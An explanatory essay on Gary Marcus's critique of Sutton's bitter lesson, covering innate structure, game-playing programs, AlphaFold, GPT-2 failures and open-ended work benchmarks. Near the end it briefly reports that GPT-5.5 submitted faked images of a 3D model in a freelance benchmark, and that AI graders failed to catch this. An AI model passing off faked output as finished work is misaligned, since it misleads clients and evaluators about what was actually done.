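# Gary Marcus's critique of Sutton's bitter lesson

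## What Sutton's essay says and what Marcus objects to

The bitter lesson is the claim that in artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit more computation win in the long run over methods that build in human knowledge. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner who helped pioneer reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards), proposed it in a short essay in March 2019. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thinks Sutton overstated it. He argues that reliable AI also needs structure, knowledge and reasoning that people deliberately build in, and he had made similar arguments before Sutton's essay.

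### Neural networks and symbols

Researchers have built AI systems in two broad ways. In the symbolic tradition, people write down facts and rules in a formal notation and a program applies them. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from 1971, kept an explicit model of toy blocks, recording where each one stood, and reasoned over it as the blocks moved. Such programs work by symbol manipulation, which means they apply explicit operations to variables and structured expressions, as algebra does. A rule such as "the output equals x" holds for any value of x.

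A neural network starts without such rules. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network usually answers well, even though nobody has written down how to work out the answers. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network that learns from text to predict the next word or word fragment. Its developers usually train it further afterwards.

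Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, illustrates the difference with an experiment he first published in 1998. He trained a small network on pairs of binary numbers in which the output copies the input, so 0010 gives 0010 and 1010 gives 1010. The network then copied new numbers ending in zero correctly, such as 1110, but for 1111 it typically produced 1110, because every number in the training set ended in zero. A person sees the rule and applies it to any number. Researchers call this "generalising outside the training distribution", meaning to inputs unlike those in the training set. Marcus used a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of network, so the result does not settle what a modern LLM can do. He told the physicist Brian Greene in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"* that he still counts these experiments as his most important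 work.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) starts from the exponentially falling cost of a unit of computation. If that cost halves every two years, for example, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten. Sutton writes that most researchers have worked as though the amount available were constant, in which case building in what people know about the task is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform better.

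Sutton says that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but he gives three reasons why in practice they do. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other. People become attached to the approach they have invested in. And built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method, so that it makes poorer use of extra computation.

Sutton draws his evidence from four fields. In chess, many researchers had tried to encode how people understand the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which means working through possible moves and replies and comparing where they lead. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, though the successful programs also played against themselves to learn which positions tend to win. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence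 research agency, entrants that had built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to newer statistical methods, which used hidden Markov models and did much more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. In computer vision, early researchers had their programs look for edges or simple solid shapes. Sutton writes that today's networks use only convolution, which lets a network detect the same pattern anywhere in an image, and certain kinds of invariances, and that they perform much better.

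In his vision example, Sutton accepts convolution, which people built in, so he is not asking for a machine with nothing built in.

Sutton sums up the history of AI research in four observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher. In the long run, the gains level off, and the approach even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

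Sutton then advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because the contents of minds are, he writes, "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He says they should build in only "meta-methods", procedures that can find and capture such complexity themselves. He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". This conflicts fairly directly with Marcus, who follows the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke in doubting that a child could learn about objects and places, among other things, by association alone.

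### Three claims under one name

People now use the name "bitter lesson" for at least three different claims, and an objection to one may leave the others untouched.

Sutton makes the empirical claim that general methods with more computation have so far overtaken methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. A critic would dispute this by citing fields where hand-built knowledge stayed ahead. Sutton's advice that researchers build in only meta-methods also assumes that the remaining problems resemble chess, Go, speech and vision in the ways that matter, so someone could accept all of the history and still reject the advice.

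The remaining claim, pure scaling, is that training larger LLMs with more data and more computation is enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Sutton does not make this claim in the essay. He does not mention LLMs, and he names search alongside learning as a method that scales. He criticised LLMs on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025.

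Rogers (2026, ICLR Blogposts), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, similarly distinguishes a "soft" reading, that computation has historically beaten human knowledge, from a "hard" one, that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many researchers in natural language processing are seriously committed to the hard reading. Investors may be more committed to it. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, estimated that around half a trillion dollars had been bet on pure scaling.

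### Marcus's objection from 2018 to 2026

In January 2018, fourteen months before Sutton published his essay, Marcus (2018) had already argued against the idea that a learning system can start as a blank slate, in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He was responding to researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who had described their Go program as starting from one. Marcus replied that much of the program's strength came from mechanisms they had built into it.

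By February 2020, Marcus was disputing Sutton by name. In *The Next Decade in AI*, he quotes the essay as a clear statement of a trend away from explicit knowledge, then objects to its examples. He argues that games, object classification and speech recognition are closed domains with fixed rules or categories, whereas common sense is open-ended. Winning at Go, he writes, is very different from evaluating a news story or working out how to fix an air filter on Apollo 13 while the astronauts run short of air. Marcus leaves Sutton's history mostly unchallenged but disputes that Sutton's advice follows from it.

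Marcus and Sutton both took part in an online event that December, but it added little to this dispute. Montreal.AI's programme for *AI DEBATE 2* (2020) lists Marcus as moderator and Sutton as a speaker on the first panel. One viewer, gigasquid (2020), wrote in *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* that it was "not really a debate" but a series of three-minute presentations with discussion. According to VentureBeat's *Leading computer scientists debate the next steps for AI in 2021*, Sutton argued that AI lacks an agreed account of what an intelligent system is trying to achieve, and that reinforcement learning offers the first. He said the debate over neural networks and symbolic systems is about means, "as if we understood already what it is we are trying to do". Neither VentureBeat nor Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020) reports any direct exchange between Sutton and Marcus.

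*Game over for pure LLMs*, a post from September 2025, contains Marcus's harshest words about Sutton's essay, calling it "a truly great essay" but also "overstated, and fatally flawed". Marcus wrote that he was "finally about to go public" with his reservations at the Royal Society the following week, although he had published the objection about closed domains more than five years before. He wrote the post because Sutton had just criticised LLMs on the podcast, in terms that Marcus thought interchangeable with his own. He said they agreed on the problems but less on the solutions, since Sutton would put more weight on reinforcement learning, and Marcus more on innate constraints and on combining networks with symbols. "Maybe he's right, maybe I'm right," he wrote, adding that AI would quite likely need some of both.

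In the same post, Marcus summarizes Sutton's thesis as the view that progress has "always come from scaling, and never from hand engineering". That is stronger than what Sutton wrote. Sutton says that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term", which is hard to reconcile with "never". He also allows that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but Marcus's 2020 quotation of the passage has an ellipsis in place of that sentence. "Scaling" is also imprecise, because people had to invent and engineer hidden Markov models and learning by self-play. Sutton's point is that these methods could use more computation as it became available.

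Still, the tone Marcus attributes to Sutton is present in the essay. Sutton describes decades of knowledge-based work as "a colossal waste" of researchers' time, and writes that using computation is "the only thing that matters in the long run". Marcus's sentence would be close to a fair summary if he restored "in the long run" and changed "hand engineering" to "hand-built knowledge of the domain".

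The Royal Society talk followed on 2 October 2025, at a London event for the 75th anniversary of the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal for judging machine intelligence by conversation. Marcus had drafted two slides on the essay, one on Sutton's ideas and one on his own critique. The talk ran for 25 minutes, according to Marcus in *The Grand AGI Delusion*. *75 Years of the Turing Test*, by malm, a blogger in the audience, reports a milder criticism than "fatally flawed". According to malm, Marcus said that the bitter lesson had been broadly true of the last decade or so, but that scaling was now starting to hit its limits. His evidence included the troubled launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 that August, though this was one release from one company. On this account, Marcus conceded much of the recent history and disputed the forecast that people had based on it.

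Later that month, Marcus told another audience that Sutton had apologised for doubting him, according to Zuckerman's (2025) loosely paraphrased notes in *Govern or Be Governed*. Even if Sutton now agrees with Marcus about LLMs, that doesn't mean he has withdrawn what he wrote about chess, Go, speech and vision.

In 2026 Marcus has spoken mostly about pure scaling. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue against the hypothesis that scaling is all you need. In his conversation with Greene, Marcus said that most progress of the last couple of years had come from the harness, the ordinary program code around a model that runs its loop, calls its tools and handles its output. He said the harness "is really symbolic AI". In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gave that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In an on-stage interview summarised in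 Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he said that the further breakthroughs AGI requires would take at least a decade.

Such remarks are stronger objections to pure scaling than to Sutton's position. If hand-written code around a model helps today, Sutton can explain this with his second observation, that human knowledge helps in the short term, and expect a more general method to overtake it. Marcus, however, expects such code to remain necessary.

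### What Marcus wants built in

Marcus is not asking anyone to give up deep learning. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he already argued that neural networks need symbols as well. One commenter on Hacker News accused him of retreating from "LLMs are the wrong approach" to the much weaker claim that LLMs need help from other software. Another replied by quoting Marcus's 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, in which he saw no need "to abandon deep learning" and described it as "one tool among many". The quotation shows that he was proposing a mixture well before the labs built their present tools, but he has been less definite about how much of the mixture has to be symbolic. The usual name for such mixtures, neurosymbolic AI, does little to clarify this because it covers any combination of neural networks with symbol manipulation, from an LLM that calls a separate program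 to a network with symbolic operations inside it.

Across these writings Marcus asks for three things. The first is innate structure, meaning algorithms, forms of representation or knowledge that a system has before it learns from experience. The second is explicit knowledge of the world, some of it abstract and causal, in a form that a program can share and use to update an internal model of events. The third is symbolic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions by applying explicit operations to variables and structured expressions.

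## Innate structure: the argument from game-playing programs

Marcus based his 2018 case for innate structure on DeepMind's programs for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

### Marcus's formula

Marcus describes the cognition of an animal or a machine as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

- a stands for innate algorithms, the procedures a system starts with, such as a rule for adjusting its weights.
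- r stands for innate representational formats, the forms in which it can store information, such as a grid or a tree.
- k stands for innate knowledge, such as the rules of a game.
- e stands for experience.

The first three variables can be general or specific to one domain. Marcus doesn't define f or say how to measure the variables, so the formula is a checklist of what a system might have before it learns. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero, perhaps consisting of a single operation that adjusts weights in response to rewards.

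Marcus points out that no learner can be entirely blank. He cites Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A learner that does well on some problems must therefore have a bias that suits them. In Marcus's 1998 copying experiment, for instance, the training examples fitted both "copy all four digits" and "copy the first three and write 0", so the network's built-in bias determined which rule it followed.

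The theorem implies only that some bias is necessary, so it does not settle how much to build in. It also averages over every conceivable problem, including ones where the past does not help predict the future. Real problems share regularities, and one weak, general bias might be enough to exploit them. Sutton accepts convolution, which is a built-in bias, so his position is consistent with the theorem.

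### What DeepMind built in

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in October 2017, described the program AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations. It runs 1,600 simulations per move and usually finds better moves than the network alone. The program plays against itself, adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner, and searches again with the improved network. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

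Marcus replied that a, r and k (innate algorithms, representational formats and knowledge) were all nonzero. The programmers had supplied the tree search, which is both an algorithm and a tree-shaped form of representation. They had also supplied the rules, the structure of the board, the convolutional layers and the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections.

Silver and colleagues disclosed most of this, listing the rules, the scoring method, the 19 × 19 grid and the symmetries as built-in domain knowledge. Their list covers only what someone would have to replace to teach the program a different game, so it leaves out tree search and convolution. DeepMind therefore takes a blank slate to mean no human games or strategy, while Marcus takes it to mean nothing at all before learning. DeepMind (2017) told the public that the system starts with a network that "knows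 nothing about the game of Go". That is true of the network's random initial weights, but not of the whole program.

DeepMind's 2015 Atari system had less built in than AlphaGo Zero. It learned video games from the pixels, the score and the available joystick moves. AlphaZero, which followed AlphaGo Zero in December 2017 and also played chess and shogi, had more built in than the Atari system but less than AlphaGo Zero.

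| Built-in part | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Atari system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Convolution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules of the game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Board symmetries | Yes | No | No |

### The argument, premise by premise

Marcus's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. DeepMind presented its programs as having started from a blank slate.
2. They had not, because programmers had built in search, convolution, rules and, in AlphaGo Zero, symmetries.
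3. These built-in parts explain some of the programs' success.
4. Other hard problems will need built-in parts of their own.
5. So AI needs more innate structure.

The first two premises are sound if one accepts Marcus's definition of a blank slate. The evidence for the third varies from part to part.

Tree search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated their programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, scored 5,185 with search. Its network alone, choosing moves without search, scored 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

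The symmetries mattered less. Marcus noted that DeepMind had left them out of AlphaZero's chess experiments, where they would presumably have done harm, since pawns only move forward. But *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that DeepMind left them out for Go too, and that AlphaZero still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The comparison was not clean, because AlphaZero trained on batches of positions twice as large for the same number of steps, and DeepMind had changed other parts of the procedure. Still, the result fits Sutton's view that more computation can make up for less built-in knowledge.

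A program given human knowledge of how to play Go did worse than one without it. AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it also used handcrafted features and was first trained on human games. It lost 89 games to 11 against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days.

Marcus also supports the third premise with a conjecture that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go, failed, and did not report the failure. His only reason for suspecting a secret trial is that it would have been easy to run. The system would plausibly have played Go badly. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues wrote in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) that methods of this type, which learn good moves directly and don't look ahead, were far behind in chess and Go. But the Atari system lacked several things, so a failure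 would not show which of them Go required.

Marcus calls the positive part of his argument the weaker one. As far as he knew, nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many problems. He expected the fourth premise to hold partly because researchers had already needed different machinery for Atari, board games and poker. He thought language would probably require operations on syntactic trees, and problems involving social coalitions would probably require a theory of mind, an understanding of what others think and want.

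### Infants, animals and the list of ten

Marcus's other reason for expecting AI to need innate structure is that animals have so much of it. Newborn babies can distinguish speech from closely matched artificial sounds. A 2017 study found that fetuses late in pregnancy distinguish upright faces from inverted ones. Newborn chicks seem to recognise faces, and many animals can walk within moments of birth. A newborn's brain has its basic structure even without synaptic transmission, the main route by which experience reaches the brain.

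Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which cannot learn by falling because a fall could kill it. This is good evidence for innate structure in animals, but machines differ because a program can, for example, lose millions of games of Go without harm. Marcus accepts that whether artificial general intelligence needs similar innate structure is an open empirical question.

Some people reply that evolution is a form of learning. Marcus objects that this makes the word "learning" cover everything, and that evolution is a way of building prior knowledge into an animal. But evolution also fits Sutton's view. Sutton wants the search for good approximations to the world to be "by our methods, not by us", and evolution found the ibex's reflexes without a designer. Innate structure in animals is therefore a weak argument for having engineers write such structure by hand.

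Marcus presented a list of what he would build in on 5 October 2017, in a debate at New York University with Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who worked there and at Facebook. The title of the event was NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*. The ten candidates were:

- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations
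- operations over variables
- a distinction between types and tokens, such as dogs in general and one particular dog
- a capacity to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and individuals that persist over time
- a way to represent affordances, meaning what one can do with an object
- contiguity in space and time
- causality
- translational invariance, which lets a system recognise something wherever it appears
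- the ability to weigh costs against benefits

The moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, asked LeCun about the list, and LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate. He explained his position further in a February 2018 discussion, which Abigail See moderated and summarised in *deep learning structure and innate priors* (2018). LeCun called structure a "necessary evil", because any assumption that people build in will be wrong for some of the data. He said that a similar network without the constraints would work just as well but take longer to train. He guessed that convolutional networks, his own best-known contribution, might be obsolete in ten years. Marcus had already quoted LeCun's 1989 paper on such networks against him, because it began from the premise that good generalisation requires some prior knowledge of the task. LeCun's 1989 and 2018 positions are compatible if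 the need for such knowledge shrinks as computation grows, which is close to what Sutton thinks.

Sutton's essay, published seventeen months after the NYU debate, warns against building in four things, three of which are on Marcus's list: objects, space (as places and paths) and symmetries (as translational invariance). The fourth, agents, isn't on the list, but Marcus later wrote that the ability to infer other people's intentions perhaps belonged there.

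Sutton and Marcus disagree about whether a simple idea of an object helps or hinders a learner. Sutton expects any simple version to limit the system eventually. Marcus is sympathetic to Spelke's view that infants start with thin "cores" of knowledge, which experience fills in.

### Tree search as evidence for both sides

Sutton and Marcus each count the success of tree search in Go as evidence for his own view. Sutton names search as one of two methods that seem to scale arbitrarily with computation. Marcus calls it symbolic machinery that DeepMind built in by hand, and notes that nativists, including Noam Chomsky and himself, had long argued that learning a language requires innate machinery for handling trees.

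Sutton and Marcus can both be right, because Sutton asks whether a method is general and improves with more computation, while Marcus asks whether the system learned it. Tree search is general, at least across board games, and AlphaZero did not learn it. Sutton accepts powerful built-in algorithms (a) and objects mainly to putting human ideas about the world into representations (r) and knowledge (k). The success of tree search therefore doesn't settle their disagreement. It would be more informative to remove game rules, convolution or geometry and see whether performance suffers.

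### MuZero and searchless chess

DeepMind built MuZero without most of the game rules that AlphaZero had been given. AlphaZero's search relied on a simulator that computed the position after each move, supplied the legal moves and detected the end of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that learns from play. One part of the network turns the board into a set of numbers, another predicts how a move would change those numbers, and a third uses them to predict good moves and the likely winner. Tree search then runs on these predictions. MuZero still receives the legal moves for the current position, and its network is convolutional, like AlphaZero's.

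MuZero slightly surpassed AlphaZero at Go and matched its superhuman level at chess and shogi. The same algorithm set a record across 57 Atari games, with a median score of 2,041% relative to human testers, compared with 1,921% for the previous best system.

These results count against two things Marcus expected in 2018. He thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it removed more human knowledge, but it removed more and did as well. He also thought one system for both Atari and board games would probably need more innate machinery than either separate system had. MuZero started with less built-in knowledge of its games than AlphaZero, although its learned model is an extra piece of human design.

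There was better evidence for Marcus's belief in tree search. When the researchers trained a comparable network without search on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, it learned more slowly and reached a much lower score.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) went further and built a chess program that does not search while it plays. The program is a transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, with 270 million parameters and no convolution. It reads the position as a string of text, estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and plays the move with the highest estimate. On the website Lichess it was rated 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. In a separate tournament it was also rated 2,299, while AlphaZero was rated 2,470 with search and AlphaZero's better network was rated 1,992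 without search.

However, the transformer had learned from a program that searches. Its training data contained 15.3 billion judgements of moves, all made by the chess engine Stockfish 16, which would have taken a single process about 8,864 days to produce. Stockfish's own evaluation network had learned from an earlier version that used human chess heuristics. On Lichess, Stockfish chose the move when the transformer's top five options all looked more than 99% certain to win, because the transformer sometimes failed to finish such games. The experiment shows that a network can learn much of what a search finds, but not that it could have discovered as much without search.

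Structure designed for chess was also still useful. Ruoss and colleagues report that the chess-specific transformer from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) played better than their own model at a comparable size and used less computation.

### AlphaFold and built-in geometry

Protein prediction is a closer test of Sutton's advice about symmetries. Rotating a protein doesn't change its shape. Designers can build this fact into a network by making it equivariant, so that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. DeepMind did this in AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It also gave each amino acid its own frame of reference, and its training penalised chemically implausible shapes.

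Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) dropped the frames, the equivariance and the penalties in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. AlphaFold 3 starts with random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. It predicts proteins more accurately than AlphaFold 2 and also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. DeepMind changed many things at once, so the improvement doesn't show that dropping the geometry helped. Tests on AlphaFold 2 provide more direct evidence. Removing most of the complexity of the part that builds the final shape had only a modest effect on accuracy.

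The simpler design led to errors. In one benchmark, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions violated chirality, meaning that they showed the mirror image of a structure, although the program had received correct reference structures. It also tended to predict orderly shapes for regions that have none. To reduce this, DeepMind added predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2 to the training data. Like the searchless chess program, AlphaFold 3 therefore learned partly from a system with more built in.

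Researchers have since tested more directly whether built-in symmetry becomes less valuable as data and computation grow, with mixed results. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained networks to predict how rigid bodies interact. Equivariant networks, which have the symmetry built in, needed less data, but ordinary ones caught up after enough passes through data that included rotated copies (data augmentation). For any given amount of computation, the equivariant networks still performed better. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes the opposite experience in large scientific projects such as AlphaFold 3, where augmentation performed about as well with less computation. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) cites work suggesting that exact symmetry may even hinder scaling as data grows, but calls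 for more side-by-side comparisons.

Whether a network needs built-in structure depends partly on whether its training data covers every case. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), an ordinary network trained with augmentation over all orientations did as well as an equivariant one on the task itself. But if training covers only some orientations, nothing in an ordinary network's design extends the pattern to the rest. Marcus's 1998 network had the same problem with numbers ending in one. Even full coverage may not be enough. In *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026), networks trained with augmentation missed the target that equivariant networks reached, and matched the equivariant networks only after their answers were averaged over all the transformed versions of each input.

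Augmentation also takes human knowledge, because someone has to know which rotations leave the answer unchanged. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a more general version of this objection in *A Better Lesson*, published in March 2019, a week after Sutton's essay. He argues that people who design networks, training sets and labels are still supplying human knowledge, and that it is "sleight of hand" to ignore their work. He thinks a fair comparison should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and energy. Brooks is Marcus's nearest ally here, although he does not ask for innate symbols.

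AlphaGo Zero gives Brooks a good example. Silver and colleagues found that a better type of network, taken from image recognition, improved play by more than 600 Elo points. Sutton can accept this, because the design contains no knowledge of Go. Augmentation is harder for him to dismiss, because it moves a fact about space from innate knowledge (k) into experience (e), so the system doesn't have to discover it. But this one fact is a much smaller addition than the ten items Marcus proposed.

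## Human knowledge: does the lesson hold outside closed domains?

Go has a fixed board, fixed rules and a definite winner. Most problems that people want AI to solve have none of these, and Marcus's most direct objection to Sutton is that we can learn little about such problems from success at Go.

### Closed and open-ended domains

Marcus made this objection in his 2020 paper, where he counted games, object classification and speech recognition as closed domains and common sense as open-ended. Nobody can list in advance the situations that require common sense. When researchers apply sheer computing power to open-ended tasks such as conversation, Marcus writes, the results are "invariably too pointillistic and spotty to be reliable". By "pointillistic" he means that a system gets many cases right and then fails unpredictably on others that look similar. If he is right, Sutton's history gives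 no reason to leave human knowledge out of a system that must handle everyday situations.

Marcus doesn't give a test for telling closed domains from open-ended ones, and some of his examples have features of both. An object classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels, but there is no limit to the photographs it might receive. Marcus's paper shows a classifier that recognises school buses but fails on one lying on its side on a snowy road, which is the kind of failure he expects in open-ended domains. In speech recognition, a transcript is either right or wrong, but people constantly say new sentences, and a listener often needs the meaning to tell similar-sounding words apart.

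Sutton also claims more than Marcus's list suggests, since at least one of his examples extends to an open-ended domain. He writes that the victory of statistical methods in speech recognition led, over decades, to a major change in "all of natural language processing", a field that includes translation and question answering.

It therefore seems better to treat the contrast between closed and open domains as a matter of degree. Domains vary in how fully people can list the possible situations and how clearly they can score an answer. Go is at one extreme on both, and judging a news story is near the other. Sutton's evidence from 2019 is weaker for tasks closer to the news story, which is a gap in his argument, but it doesn't follow that hand-built knowledge would do better there.

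### The dry cleaning and the frogs

Instead of ever-larger networks, Marcus wanted systems with explicit knowledge and an internal model of the current situation, which they would update as things happen. He compared such a model to a video game's record of each character's location, health and possessions. The game updates this record after every move and uses it to determine what can happen next.

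He illustrated the need for such a model with GPT-2, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2019. One prompt was about someone who had dropped off clothes at the dry cleaner's the day before and had yet to pick them up. Asked where the clothes were, GPT-2 continued with "at my mom's house". In another test, two of six frogs on a log leave and three join, and GPT-2 gave the new total as seventeen instead of seven.

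Both answers are of the right type, a place and a number. Marcus took this to show that GPT-2 had learned which kinds of words follow which, but wasn't keeping track of the situation. A program with an internal model would have recorded that the clothes were at the cleaner's, found that nothing had moved them since, and answered that they were still there. It would have changed the number of frogs from six to four and then to seven.

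The tests are good evidence that GPT-2 was unreliable at tracking simple events, but weaker evidence for Marcus's central claim that systems without detailed, structured internal models "will forever resemble GPT-2". A larger network might learn to keep track of clothes and frogs without anyone designing a way for it to record them.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on Marcus's old examples and published the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. GPT-2 had failed nine of the prompts in Marcus's January 2020 essay for The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. The newer model got five to seven of those nine right, depending on how strictly one marks. Alexander also gave it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed.

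The dry cleaning question was among those six. The original GPT-3 had answered "I have a lot of clothes", while the newer one said the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. Alexander didn't rerun the frog prompt, but the model correctly answered two similar counting questions, about trophies and cookies. He also tried variations on the prompts, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's exact words.

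Alexander thought some of the remaining errors came from the wording of the prompts. One prompt described leaving keys in a pub and going home, and the model had to complete a sentence about where the keys were "now". It continued the text as a story in which the keys had moved. When he rewrote the prompt as a question and answer, the model answered that the keys were on the table in the bar. He concluded that Marcus might still be right that LLMs lack some essential part of intelligence, but that none of the listed failures showed what it was, since later models kept succeeding where earlier ones had failed.

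In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the new systems were more likely to answer any given question correctly. He denied that this addressed the underlying problem, a lack of internal models of the world, and said that he and his collaborator Ernest Davis could still break the new systems easily. Davis also found that Alexander had retested only the questions the older model got wrong, so he could see improvements but not new errors. When Davis gave the newer model all the questions that he and Marcus had used on GPT-3, the gains were much more modest, and it got some questions wrong that GPT-3 had got right.

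These results also don't clearly support scaling, because the newer model's success was not simply a result of its size. Marcus identifies the model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback.

Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in a second post on Astral Codex Ten, because he expected that too. They disagreed about what such failures mean. Marcus thinks they reveal a missing component. Alexander suggested that human world models are themselves very deep pattern-matching, which appears gradually as a brain or network grows. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3. A test of one child is weak evidence, but the result illustrates his point that a poor score can come from a weaker version of the right mechanism. He put the odds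 that his theory is right at close to 50-50.

### What would count against Marcus

Even if later models can fix every example without weakening Marcus's case, his next reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, described a result that would weaken it. Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT-10, just like GPT-3 but bigger, could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives and tell us when to laugh. He put the chance that AI would have to embrace symbol manipulation at 80%, while Alexander put it at 34%.

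This is a fair test of pure scaling, but hardly of Sutton's lesson. Developers now train their models with extensive reinforcement learning and connect them to tools, so no leading system is "just bigger" than GPT-3, and one could pass every part of the test about novels and films without obliging Marcus to make the video. Sutton would count the additional reinforcement learning as support for his lesson, since it is a general method that uses more computation. Testing the objection about closed domains requires checking whether systems that rely mainly on learning become reliable at open-ended work without people writing down the knowledge it requires.

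### Freelance projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such a test. It introduces a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the design. There are 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Each includes a client's brief, input files and a professional's finished work, which typically took 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

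| Results published | System | Projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

These projects are open-ended in most of the ways that matter to Marcus. The briefs have no fixed format, the agent has to work out what the client wants, and there is no rule for scoring a logo or a floor plan. The more than sixfold rise in about eight months is evidence that recent methods are not confined to closed domains. However, in July Fable 5 still failed on more than four-fifths of the projects it attempted, too many for clients to rely on it.

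The rise also has more than one cause. In the July round, agents could operate a computer and had 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending the work back for changes. 新智元 reports that Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times what the other models had, because it cost more to run. The scores therefore measure models together with their tools and harnesses, and don't show what a larger network would do alone.

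Some of the failures are the kind Marcus would recognise. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. AI graders did badly at such checks and overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has measured unreliability in another way, by giving models its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, meaning they met about two-thirds of the requirements. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, although the two newest were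 at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capability.

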